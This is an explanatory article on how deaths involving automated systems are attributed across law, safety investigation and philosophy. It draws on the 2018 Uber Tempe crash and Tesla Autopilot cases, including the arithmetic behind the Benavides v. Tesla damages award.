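# How deaths involving automated systems are attributed, and what this does to liability, harm counts and perceptions of AI risk

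## What does it mean to say that an automated system caused a death?

An automated system is a machine or program that does a task with little or no human action while it runs. Different systems steer cars, adjust aircraft controls, decide who gets medical cover, hold conversations, or propose targets for air strikes. People have died in events involving each of these kinds. After such a death, a coroner, an accident investigator, a prosecutor, a jury, a regulator and a reporter may each name a cause. Their answers often differ even when nobody disputes the facts, partly because they follow different attribution conventions, the written or habitual rules by which institutions decide what or who counts as the cause of a death. The convention used affects who pays compensation, which deaths a company must report, and how many deaths enter the statistics on artificial intelligence (AI).

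In a hypothetical crash, a car hits and kills a pedestrian at night. The driver was looking at a phone, and the car's automatic emergency brake did not activate.

### Four questions about one death

The pedestrian's death raises four separate questions. The first is what caused it, meaning how events led to it. The second is who is morally to blame, which depends on what people knew, what they intended and what they could have done instead. The third is who is legally liable, meaning who must pay or be punished, which depends on the country's laws. The fourth is what should change to prevent similar deaths.

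These are easy to confuse because the word "responsible" covers most of them. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) use a division from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility. They argue that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot be liable or blameworthy, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. So even if the brake is a cause of the pedestrian's death, the blame and liability have to fall on a person or company. They may fall on the wrong one. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

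People often cause harm without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but if the doctor didn't know about the side effect, perhaps nobody should blame him. A lawyer for the family would reply that he should have known. Under strict liability, a defendant can also owe damages without having been at fault.

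Preventing future deaths is even less closely tied to what caused a past one. A street lamp might be the cheapest way to save the next pedestrian, though few people would say that the lack of one killed the last. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, considers its safety recommendations its most important product, and these may address deficiencies not directly related to the cause it finds.

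### Kinds of automation

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, with at most warnings or momentary help, such as from an emergency brake like the one in the invented crash. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, known as partial automation, handles both while the driver must watch the road. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task without a supervising driver, at least in some conditions. At Level 3 a person must still take over when the system signals. Level 4 needs no such person within its set conditions, and a Level 5 car would go wherever a human could drive.

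The levels divide up the work but don't measure how well anyone does it. A person may also be assigned a role they can't perform. Porter and colleagues consider a role appropriate only if the holder can practically fulfil it, and they give the example of expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly as an unrealistic demand.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between fixed-rule and learned systems. A fixed-rule system follows instructions that engineers wrote, for example to brake if the radar echo stays above a certain strength for a certain time. After a crash, an investigator can often find the rule, the number in it and the person who approved that number. A learned system, such as an image recognition system or a chatbot, gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from explicit instructions. Its makers are less able to predict its outputs,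 and there may be no faulty line of code to find. The distinction also affects which deaths count as AI deaths. The flight-control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, followed fixed rules, so a count limited to learned systems would exclude those deaths.

### The but-for test and its long list

Courts in English-speaking countries usually begin by asking whether the victim would have come to harm but for the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the appeal of this but-for test is that it isolates whether the act made a difference. A but-for cause of a death is anything without which the death would not have happened.

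The but-for test counts too many things as causes. If an attentive driver would have stopped in time, the driver's inattention is a but-for cause. If a working brake would have stopped the car, so is the brake's failure. But so are the engineer's choice of threshold, the manager's approval of it, the message that lit up the phone, the city's decision to leave the street dark, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and even the pedestrian's birth. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) quotes the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause is all the conditions together and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them".

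The but-for test sometimes identifies no cause. Suppose the road was so wet that the car could have stopped in time only if the driver had been alert and the brake had worked. Correcting either failure alone would not have saved the pedestrian, so neither is a but-for cause, which seems absurd. For such cases, Porter and colleagues recommend the NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Both failures pass this test because either one, on a road that wet, was enough to result in the pedestrian's death.

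Courts shorten the list of causes with a second requirement, "proximate" or "legal" cause. It has no precise definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the usual formulas as platitudes, but court decisions follow some patterns. A defendant is not excused because the victim was unusually frail, but is excused if the death resulted from a freakish coincidence. An intervening act, meaning a free human act between the earlier cause and the death, may also break the legal chain, though generally only if the later person acted on purpose or, sometimes, recklessly. Under that rule, a driver who was merely negligent would not break the chain between the people who designed the brake and the pedestrian's death.

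### How people pick "the" cause

Outside philosophy, people rarely list every but-for cause of a death. They pick one or a few and call those the cause, a habit psychologists call causal selection. Most public arguments over whether "the AI" or "the driver" killed somebody are about which cause to select, and the people arguing more or less agree on the but-for facts.

The classic account is *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985), by Hart and his fellow jurist Tony Honoré. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws two principles from it. The first is that people tend to identify something abnormal as the cause. Fires need oxygen, but people say a short circuit or lightning caused the fire because oxygen is always there. If a fire broke out in a laboratory that takes special care to keep oxygen out, they might well name the oxygen. What counts as normal therefore depends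 on context, and Hart and Honoré stressed that it is often a product of habit and convention. An omission can also count as a cause when something that normally prevents the harm fails to do so.

When few cars had automatic brakes, nobody would have listed the lack of them as the cause of a death. Once drivers expect automatic brakes, a brake that fails to activate departs from the normal course of events, so people may call it "the cause", even though the physical sequence may be the same as before.

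The second principle is choice. When people judge what caused an outcome, they give special weight to free, deliberate and informed human acts, especially if the person intended the outcome, and they do so even when the act was predictable. They will therefore tend to see an officer who approves an air strike as more of a cause of the resulting deaths than the program that proposed the target.

Legal scholars have mostly rejected Hart and Honoré's theory. Jane Stapleton called judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan" that hides policy decisions, and critics pointed out that Hart and Honoré had relied on their own intuitions about English usage. Summers accepts this criticism of their method but notes that the critics had no data either. He argues that later experiments support both principles, with refinements. Even so, this would explain how judges reason, not show that they should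 reason that way, and Hart and Honoré left open whether the law should follow common sense.

One of the experiments, about pens, has become a standard example. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants are allowed to take and professors are not, though professors take them anyway. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take a message. Both acts contributed to the problem in the same way. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

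Hitchcock and Knobe explain this in terms of norms. When something abnormal happens, people imagine the more normal thing happening instead, and if that would have prevented the bad outcome, they call the abnormal event the cause. "Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen, and the standards for what ought to happen include moral rules, institutional policies and, for artefacts, proper functioning. A rival explanation is that people first decide whom to blame and then adjust their causal judgment to fit. To test between the two, Hitchcock and Knobe ran a study with 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had a doctorate in philosophy. In one story, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist properly approves it as well, and the patient recovers. Although there was nothing to blame anyone for, respondents still tended to credit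 the recovery to the rule-breaking doctor more than to the pharmacist, which favours the explanation based on norms.

Whether people say an automated system caused a death depends partly on whether it worked properly. Suppose a car's automatic brake fails to stop for a pedestrian in the dark. If its written specification excluded that situation, the brake worked as designed and violated no norm of its own, so attention shifts to the driver. If a sensor had come loose, attention shifts back to the car. A learned system is harder to judge because its makers may be able to specify only an average failure rate, such as one missed pedestrian in several thousand. A single miss is then within normal performance but also a clear failure to do what the system is for, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it worked properly.

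Hitchcock and Knobe also defend the habit of naming the rule-breaker as the cause. They argue that it is useful because it tends to point to the factor most suitable for intervention, which in their story means getting the professor to obey the rule. But the receptionist in that story had already sent the professors repeated reminders, and they kept taking pens, so a safety engineer would lock the drawer instead. The same may be true of drivers who have been told many times to watch the road. It is natural to name the driver as the cause of a crash, even if trying to change the driver's behavior is a poor way to prevent the next one.

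### Putting a number on it

Chockler and Halpern, both computer scientists, wanted a measure finer than cause or no cause. Their degree of responsibility is

1/(k+1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the factor becomes decisive. A factor that is no cause at all gets 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every vote on the winning side is already decisive and each of those six voters has degree 1.

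Suppose first that, in the invented crash, either the driver or the brake could have prevented the death alone, and both failed. If the driver had been watching the road, the pedestrian would have lived without any other fact changing, so k = 0 and the driver's degree is 1. The brake's degree is also 1, for the same reason.

On the wet road, both the driver and the brake were needed, and both failed. Correcting the driver's failure alone would not have changed the outcome. That failure becomes decisive only if we also imagine the brake working, which is one change, so k = 1 and the driver's degree is 1/2. The brake's degree is also 1/2, by the same reasoning.

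The degrees add up to 2 in the dry case, 1 in the wet case and 6 in the 6–5 election. Under comparative fault, however, jurors divide responsibility among the parties in percentages that must add up to 100. Jurors who raise the driver's share from 50 to 80 therefore cut the carmaker's to 20, even if they have learned nothing new about the brake. The law may also give a different result from the formula in the wet case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that where two omissions would each have been enough for the harm, courts predominantly hold neither party liable. But a court might not treat a defective brake as a mere omission.

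The degree of responsibility also depends on how finely the modeller divides the machine. If the modeller counts the brake's sensor and software as separate parts, and both fail on the wet road, two other things must go right before the driver's conduct makes a difference. The driver's degree of responsibility then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the driver did nothing differently. The basic formula also leaves out norms, but *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal or typical.

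A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected to have, given what they believed beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one of the rifles holds live bullets. The marksman with the live rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

### What each institution asks

The institutions that handle a death differ both in their question and in how sure they must be before they answer it.

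| Institution | What it asks | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Death certifier (physician, medical examiner or coroner) | Which disease or injury began the chain that led to death? Was the manner natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined? | Best medical opinion, with more certainty for suicide and homicide |
| Safety board | What probably caused the accident, what contributed, and what would prevent another? | "Probable"; in Australia above 66% for factors close to the accident |
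| Prosecutor | Did this person or company commit a crime that caused the death? | Beyond reasonable doubt, for a conviction |
| Civil jury | Does the defendant owe compensation, and what share of the fault is whose? | More likely than not (above 50%) |
| Safety regulator | Does the product have a dangerous defect or break a safety rule? | No single threshold: a suspicion can open an inquiry, but a forced recall needs evidence that will hold up in court |
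| Incident database | Does the event fit the database's own definition of an AI incident? | Usually a published report that implicates an AI system |
| Newspaper | What happened, and who or what was behind it? | No formal standard; editors' rules on sources, and libel law |

Official mortality statistics are compiled from death certificates, which are a poor source of information about automation. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Physician's Handbook on Medical Certification of Death* (2023) defines the underlying cause as whatever disease or injury set off the events that ended in death. If the fatal injury came from an accident or an act of violence, the underlying cause is how that happened. For the invented crash, a certifier would record the injuries, a collision between a car and a pedestrian, and "accident" as the manner of death. The standard form has an item for transport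 injuries and a line on how the injury occurred, but no box for whether a computer was steering. If a program denied somebody treatment, the certificate may well show only the disease, so researchers have to compare groups and look for excess deaths, meaning deaths above the expected number.

Certifiers' verdicts also carry less legal weight than they seem to. Hanzlick, Hunsaker and Davis (2002), in *A Guide For Manner of Death Classification*, tell medical examiners that "homicide" on a certificate is a neutral term that implies no crime, and that a certifier may write "accident" for a death that a prosecutor then charges as vehicular homicide. Their guide puts a "preponderance" of evidence at about 70% certainty, while in an American civil court the word means anything over 50%. Certifiers also disagree with each other. *Mind your manners. Part II* (1997) surveyed 198 physicians who classified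 the same 23 death scenarios, and found their answers highly variable.

Safety boards are deliberately separate from the courts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB determines one or more "probable causes" of an accident, which is its formal statement of why the accident happened. It usually adds contributing factors, which are conditions that helped cause the accident. Under the same regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, the NTSB does not investigate to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

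The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) defines a contributing factor, in its *Investigation report terminology*, as one without which the accident, its severity or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred. For factors close to the accident, "probably" means a likelihood above 66%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), compared with above 50% in Australian inquests and civil cases. Further back, the ATSB's test can be easier to meet, because the ATSB works "link by link", as its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains, and judges each factor by its effect on the next factor in the chain. An inquiry into responsibility generally judges each factor by its effect on the accident itself. Suppose it is 70% likely that a working brake would have saved the pedestrian, and 70% likely that a night-time test at the factory would have led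 to a working brake. Both links pass the ATSB's test. But if the two likelihoods are independent, the chance that the missing test made the difference to the death is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so a civil jury applying the 50% standard to the same evidence would have to find that the missing test was not a cause.

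## Who was held responsible for the Uber death in Tempe?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed the system in a Volvo XC90 and was testing it on a fixed route. Prosecutors eventually charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

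### The last six seconds

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on recordings from the car's sensors and cameras. The road was dry and had working street lamps, but there was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing. The car was traveling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected her.

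| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still |
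| 2.5 | Bicycle | Would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. As she walked across the road, it discarded her earlier positions each time its classification changed and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The software also didn't assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, so it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian.

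Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g), the system waited for a second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The safety driver got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact.

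The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module couldn't prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

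Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking toward the bottom of the centre console, and in the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. But according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was reading a company messaging program on a work phone on her knee. In either case she wasn't watching the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

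An attentive driver or the factory brake would probably have saved Herzberg. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car also braked in time. All three failures were therefore probably but-for causes, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, so anyone naming a single cause had to choose it on other grounds.

### The safety board's answer

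The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as Vasquez's failure to "monitor the driving environment" and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department had not overseen automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

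The software's failure to recognise a pedestrian is not on either list. The NTSB discussed this failure at length, but regarded errors as normal in a system under development and asked whether Uber had put enough safeguards around them. This fits Hitchcock and Knobe's account of causal selection. People expect a prototype to make mistakes, but a safety driver who looks at her phone is breaking a rule.

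The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators, and Uber, and none to safety drivers. By then Uber had put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away, and found a way to keep the Volvo's automatic braking switched on. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He blamed automation complacency for Vasquez's inattention and for Uber's decision to send her out alone.

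Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, which keeps the agency's findings separate from questions of liability. But the public may not notice the distinction. NHPR, for example, reported that the NTSB had found Vasquez's inattention to be "the main cause of the crash".

### Police, prosecutors and the courts

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver (quoted in Elish 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). The NTSB later found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the early evidence from the dashcam video suggests. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look hard to avoid. In a police test four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a pedestrian when the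 car was still 637 feet from the point of impact, though the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for one.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. In a one-page letter in March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Her decision came more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture.

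Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty the next month, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*. They argued that the jurors hadn't heard critical information before indicting her, as Phoenix New Times reported. "Probable cause" here is a criminal procedure term meaning enough evidence to justify a charge, and is unrelated to the NTSB's use of the phrase.

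The case never went to trial. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation (Maricopa County Superior Court, *Sentencing Order*, 2023). To convict her of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove that she caused Herzberg's death. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, even if nobody is hurt. The only conviction in the case therefore establishes that Vasquez took a serious risk, but not whether she was legally a cause of the death.

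At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. One of her lawyers replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Both statements were true, but the court could sentence only Vasquez because Uber was not a defendant.

Uber paid Herzberg's family in a civil settlement reached soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). A settlement requires no finding of fault, so no jury had to assign percentages of responsibility to Uber and Vasquez.

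### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

The outcome looks like an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. She argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense, and that this can happen without anyone planning it. She developed the idea from two earlier accidents.

In March 1979 over a third of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, which let more cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, and its other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the backup pumps. Two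 weeks later a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error", although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Neither pilot could feel through the control sticks what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which then came back whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. French investigators named a combination of causes, including the feedback the pilots received and their training, but American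 headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces this partly to certification rules under which an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so only the pilot can be at fault when the handover goes wrong.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its software and its manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' complaints of pain, and the press took up the story only after months of inquiry. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

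Headlines about the Tempe crash focused first on Uber and within a few days on the distracted driver, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). Uber's decisions had left Vasquez as almost the only safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber then merged the jobs, which let it put more cars on the road, while other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, kept two people in each car. Uber had cameras pointing at its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

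Even so, she differs from Elish's other operators. The control room staff at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 were trying to deal with an emergency using misleading or confusing information. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at once by pressing the brake. Uber had trained her to watch for jaywalkers and banned phones at the wheel. Her longest look away from the road that night lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash. The NTSB calls this deliberate, and it also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Both descriptions can be right, because a driver who stops watching may still be to blame even if the company could predict that some drivers would.

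Elish defines a moral crumple zone as a case where responsibility is misattributed to a person who had limited control. On the evidence, Vasquez was not wrongly blamed, because she had enough control to prevent the death. But she had no control over the disabled emergency braking, the one-second delay or the empty passenger seat, and nobody was prosecuted for those. The idea therefore explains how punishment was distributed better than it explains the finding against her. It also fits the prosecutors' decisions better than the NTSB's report, which is mostly about Uber.

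In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from the operator to the organisation. Drawing on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they argue that an accident may have no single root cause and can happen even when every component meets its specification. Uber's system reported no faults that night, and its one-second delay worked as designed. They also argue that organisations usually know about hazards beforehand and fail to act on them. Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered jaywalkers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Midway through that period, it removed the second person from its cars.

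Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that the people who operate a system are generally acting in good faith. This is sensible for an engineer, who has to design for ordinary people, but it is hard to apply to someone streaming a television show at the wheel. A prosecutor could not charge a safety culture either, because a conviction requires a defendant whose own conduct and state of mind meet the definition of a crime. However, the 18 phone violations were evidence to Uber's engineers that a rule and a threat of dismissal would not keep every driver's eyes on the road, and they would have helped a lawyer argue that Uber could foresee what Vasquez did.

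## How is blame divided between driver and carmaker when driver assistance was on?

Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road. A company that sells partial automation to the public leaves that job to the customer, who has no training for it and may have bought the system to make driving less work. Tesla's Autopilot, released in 2015, keeps the car in its lane at a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead. Tesla warns owners that they must stay attentive, and it has cited those warnings in case after case. Drivers still get most of the blame when someone dies, but crash investigators have partly blamed the design of these systems since 2016, and a jury did too in 2025.

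### Williston, Mountain View and Gardena

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S, which was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and he died when the car went under the trailer. In 2017, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed to this overreliance by letting him stop paying attention for long periods. Autopilot monitored drivers by sensing force on the steering wheel, and in the 37 minutes Brown used it on that trip, it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds.

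The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had already closed its inquiry into the crash without finding a defect. The two agencies largely agreed on the facts. NHTSA mainly asked whether the car had failed to do something it was designed to do, and Tesla had not designed its emergency braking system to respond to traffic crossing the car's path.

On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered Walter Huang's Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. The car hit the end of a barrier at about 71 mph, and Huang died. This time the NTSB named Autopilot first in the probable cause. It found that Autopilot steered into the wedge because of its limitations, and that Huang failed to respond because he was probably playing a game on his phone and relying too much on Autopilot. It listed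 Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The order probably changed because Autopilot drove the car toward a barrier at Mountain View, whereas at Williston it failed to react to a truck that should have waited.

Criminal prosecutions have focused less on design. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors, like those in the Tempe case, charged only the person behind the wheel. Riad faced two counts of vehicular manslaughter in what was apparently the first US felony case over deaths involving a widely sold partial automation system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

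Tesla also won the first civil trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

### Benavides v. Tesla

After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had pulled over to look at the stars. She died, and he was severely injured.

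McGee admitted fault. According to Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), he conceded that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention, that controlling the car was his responsibility, and that he knew it would not stop at the stop sign because he had braked there himself dozens of times. He settled separately with the Benavides family. The family and Angulo also sued Tesla, which could not argue that they had ignored its warnings. According to Marquette University Law School, this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

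According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features: geofencing to block Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, such as Card Sound Road; a camera to check that the driver was watching the road; and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

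Tesla replied that the Cadillac CT6 was the only car sold in 2019 with geofencing, and that the CT6 had a different kind of system, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Only four cars used cameras to monitor drivers. No emergency braking system at the time was designed to react to the side of a vehicle parked off the road, and one that did would also have braked for hazards that weren't there.

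Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said on a Bloomberg podcast that the car's vision system had detected the parked vehicle, but the car did not alert McGee or brake. Tesla responds that this detection came from "shadow mode", software that collected data to develop future features and was not connected to the brakes.

Tesla's case is strongest on braking. It is weaker on geofencing and cameras, which were rare in 2019 but clearly possible, since other carmakers were already selling them. McGee's history also made Tesla's monitoring look ineffective, because he had kept using Autopilot after it locked him out for not keeping his hands on the wheel.

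Tesla also argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. His inattention was certainly a but-for cause, but not necessarily the only one. It was harder for the jury to decide whether he would have groped for a phone at 62 mph if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, or if a camera had set off an alarm when he looked down. Tesla called any answer to this speculation. Electrek maintains that McGee believed Autopilot would prevent a crash. He may have believed this even though he knew it ignored stop signs, since he could still have expected it to brake for an obstacle.

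The motion repeatedly calls McGee "reckless", probably because recklessness, unlike carelessness, can break the legal link between a defect and the harm. Judge Beth Bloom had nevertheless let the main defect claims go to trial, and the jury evidently didn't think McGee's conduct relieved Tesla of liability.

The two sides also fought over the crash data. Cummings said that Tesla had deleted data from the car and that the plaintiffs got it only because their forensic expert recovered it. In a motion filed in August 2025, Tesla said the court had rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had still told the jury the data showed "consciousness of guilt". But according to Electrek, Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, because it had told the plaintiffs that the recovered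 data did not exist. The sanction weakens Tesla's account of its own behaviour but has no bearing on what caused the crash. Bloom had also ruled that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, although Cummings thought it explained the punitive award.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal, notes that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability. The jurors had to decide whether the car or its warnings were defective and whether the defect helped cause the harm, but not whether Tesla had been careless. The 33% is therefore a share of liability and doesn't measure how much moral blame they thought Tesla deserved, though the punitive damages suggest they thought it deserved a good deal.

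### How 33% became $243 million

The jury valued the harm at $129 million, made up of $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for the Benavides family. This was $20 million more than the plaintiffs had asked for. Under comparative fault, Tesla owes only its own share:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The remaining $86.43 million corresponds to McGee's 67%, and Tesla does not have to pay it. The jury then awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. It assessed these against Tesla alone, so the total is

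$42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million.

A company with a third of the fault therefore owes about 74% of the $329 million in the verdict.

Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla argues that the cap should be based only on its own share of the compensatory damages. That would limit the punitive award to 3 × $42.57 million, or $127.71 million. If the cap is based on the full $129 million, it is $387 million and the award stands. Tesla's best argument is that, if the full amount counted, a defendant who was 1% responsible for $300,000 of harm would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement that it says sets a cap of three times compensatory damages. As a fallback, Tesla argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than its share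 of the compensation.

| Possible outcome | Compensatory ($m) | Punitive ($m) | Tesla pays ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
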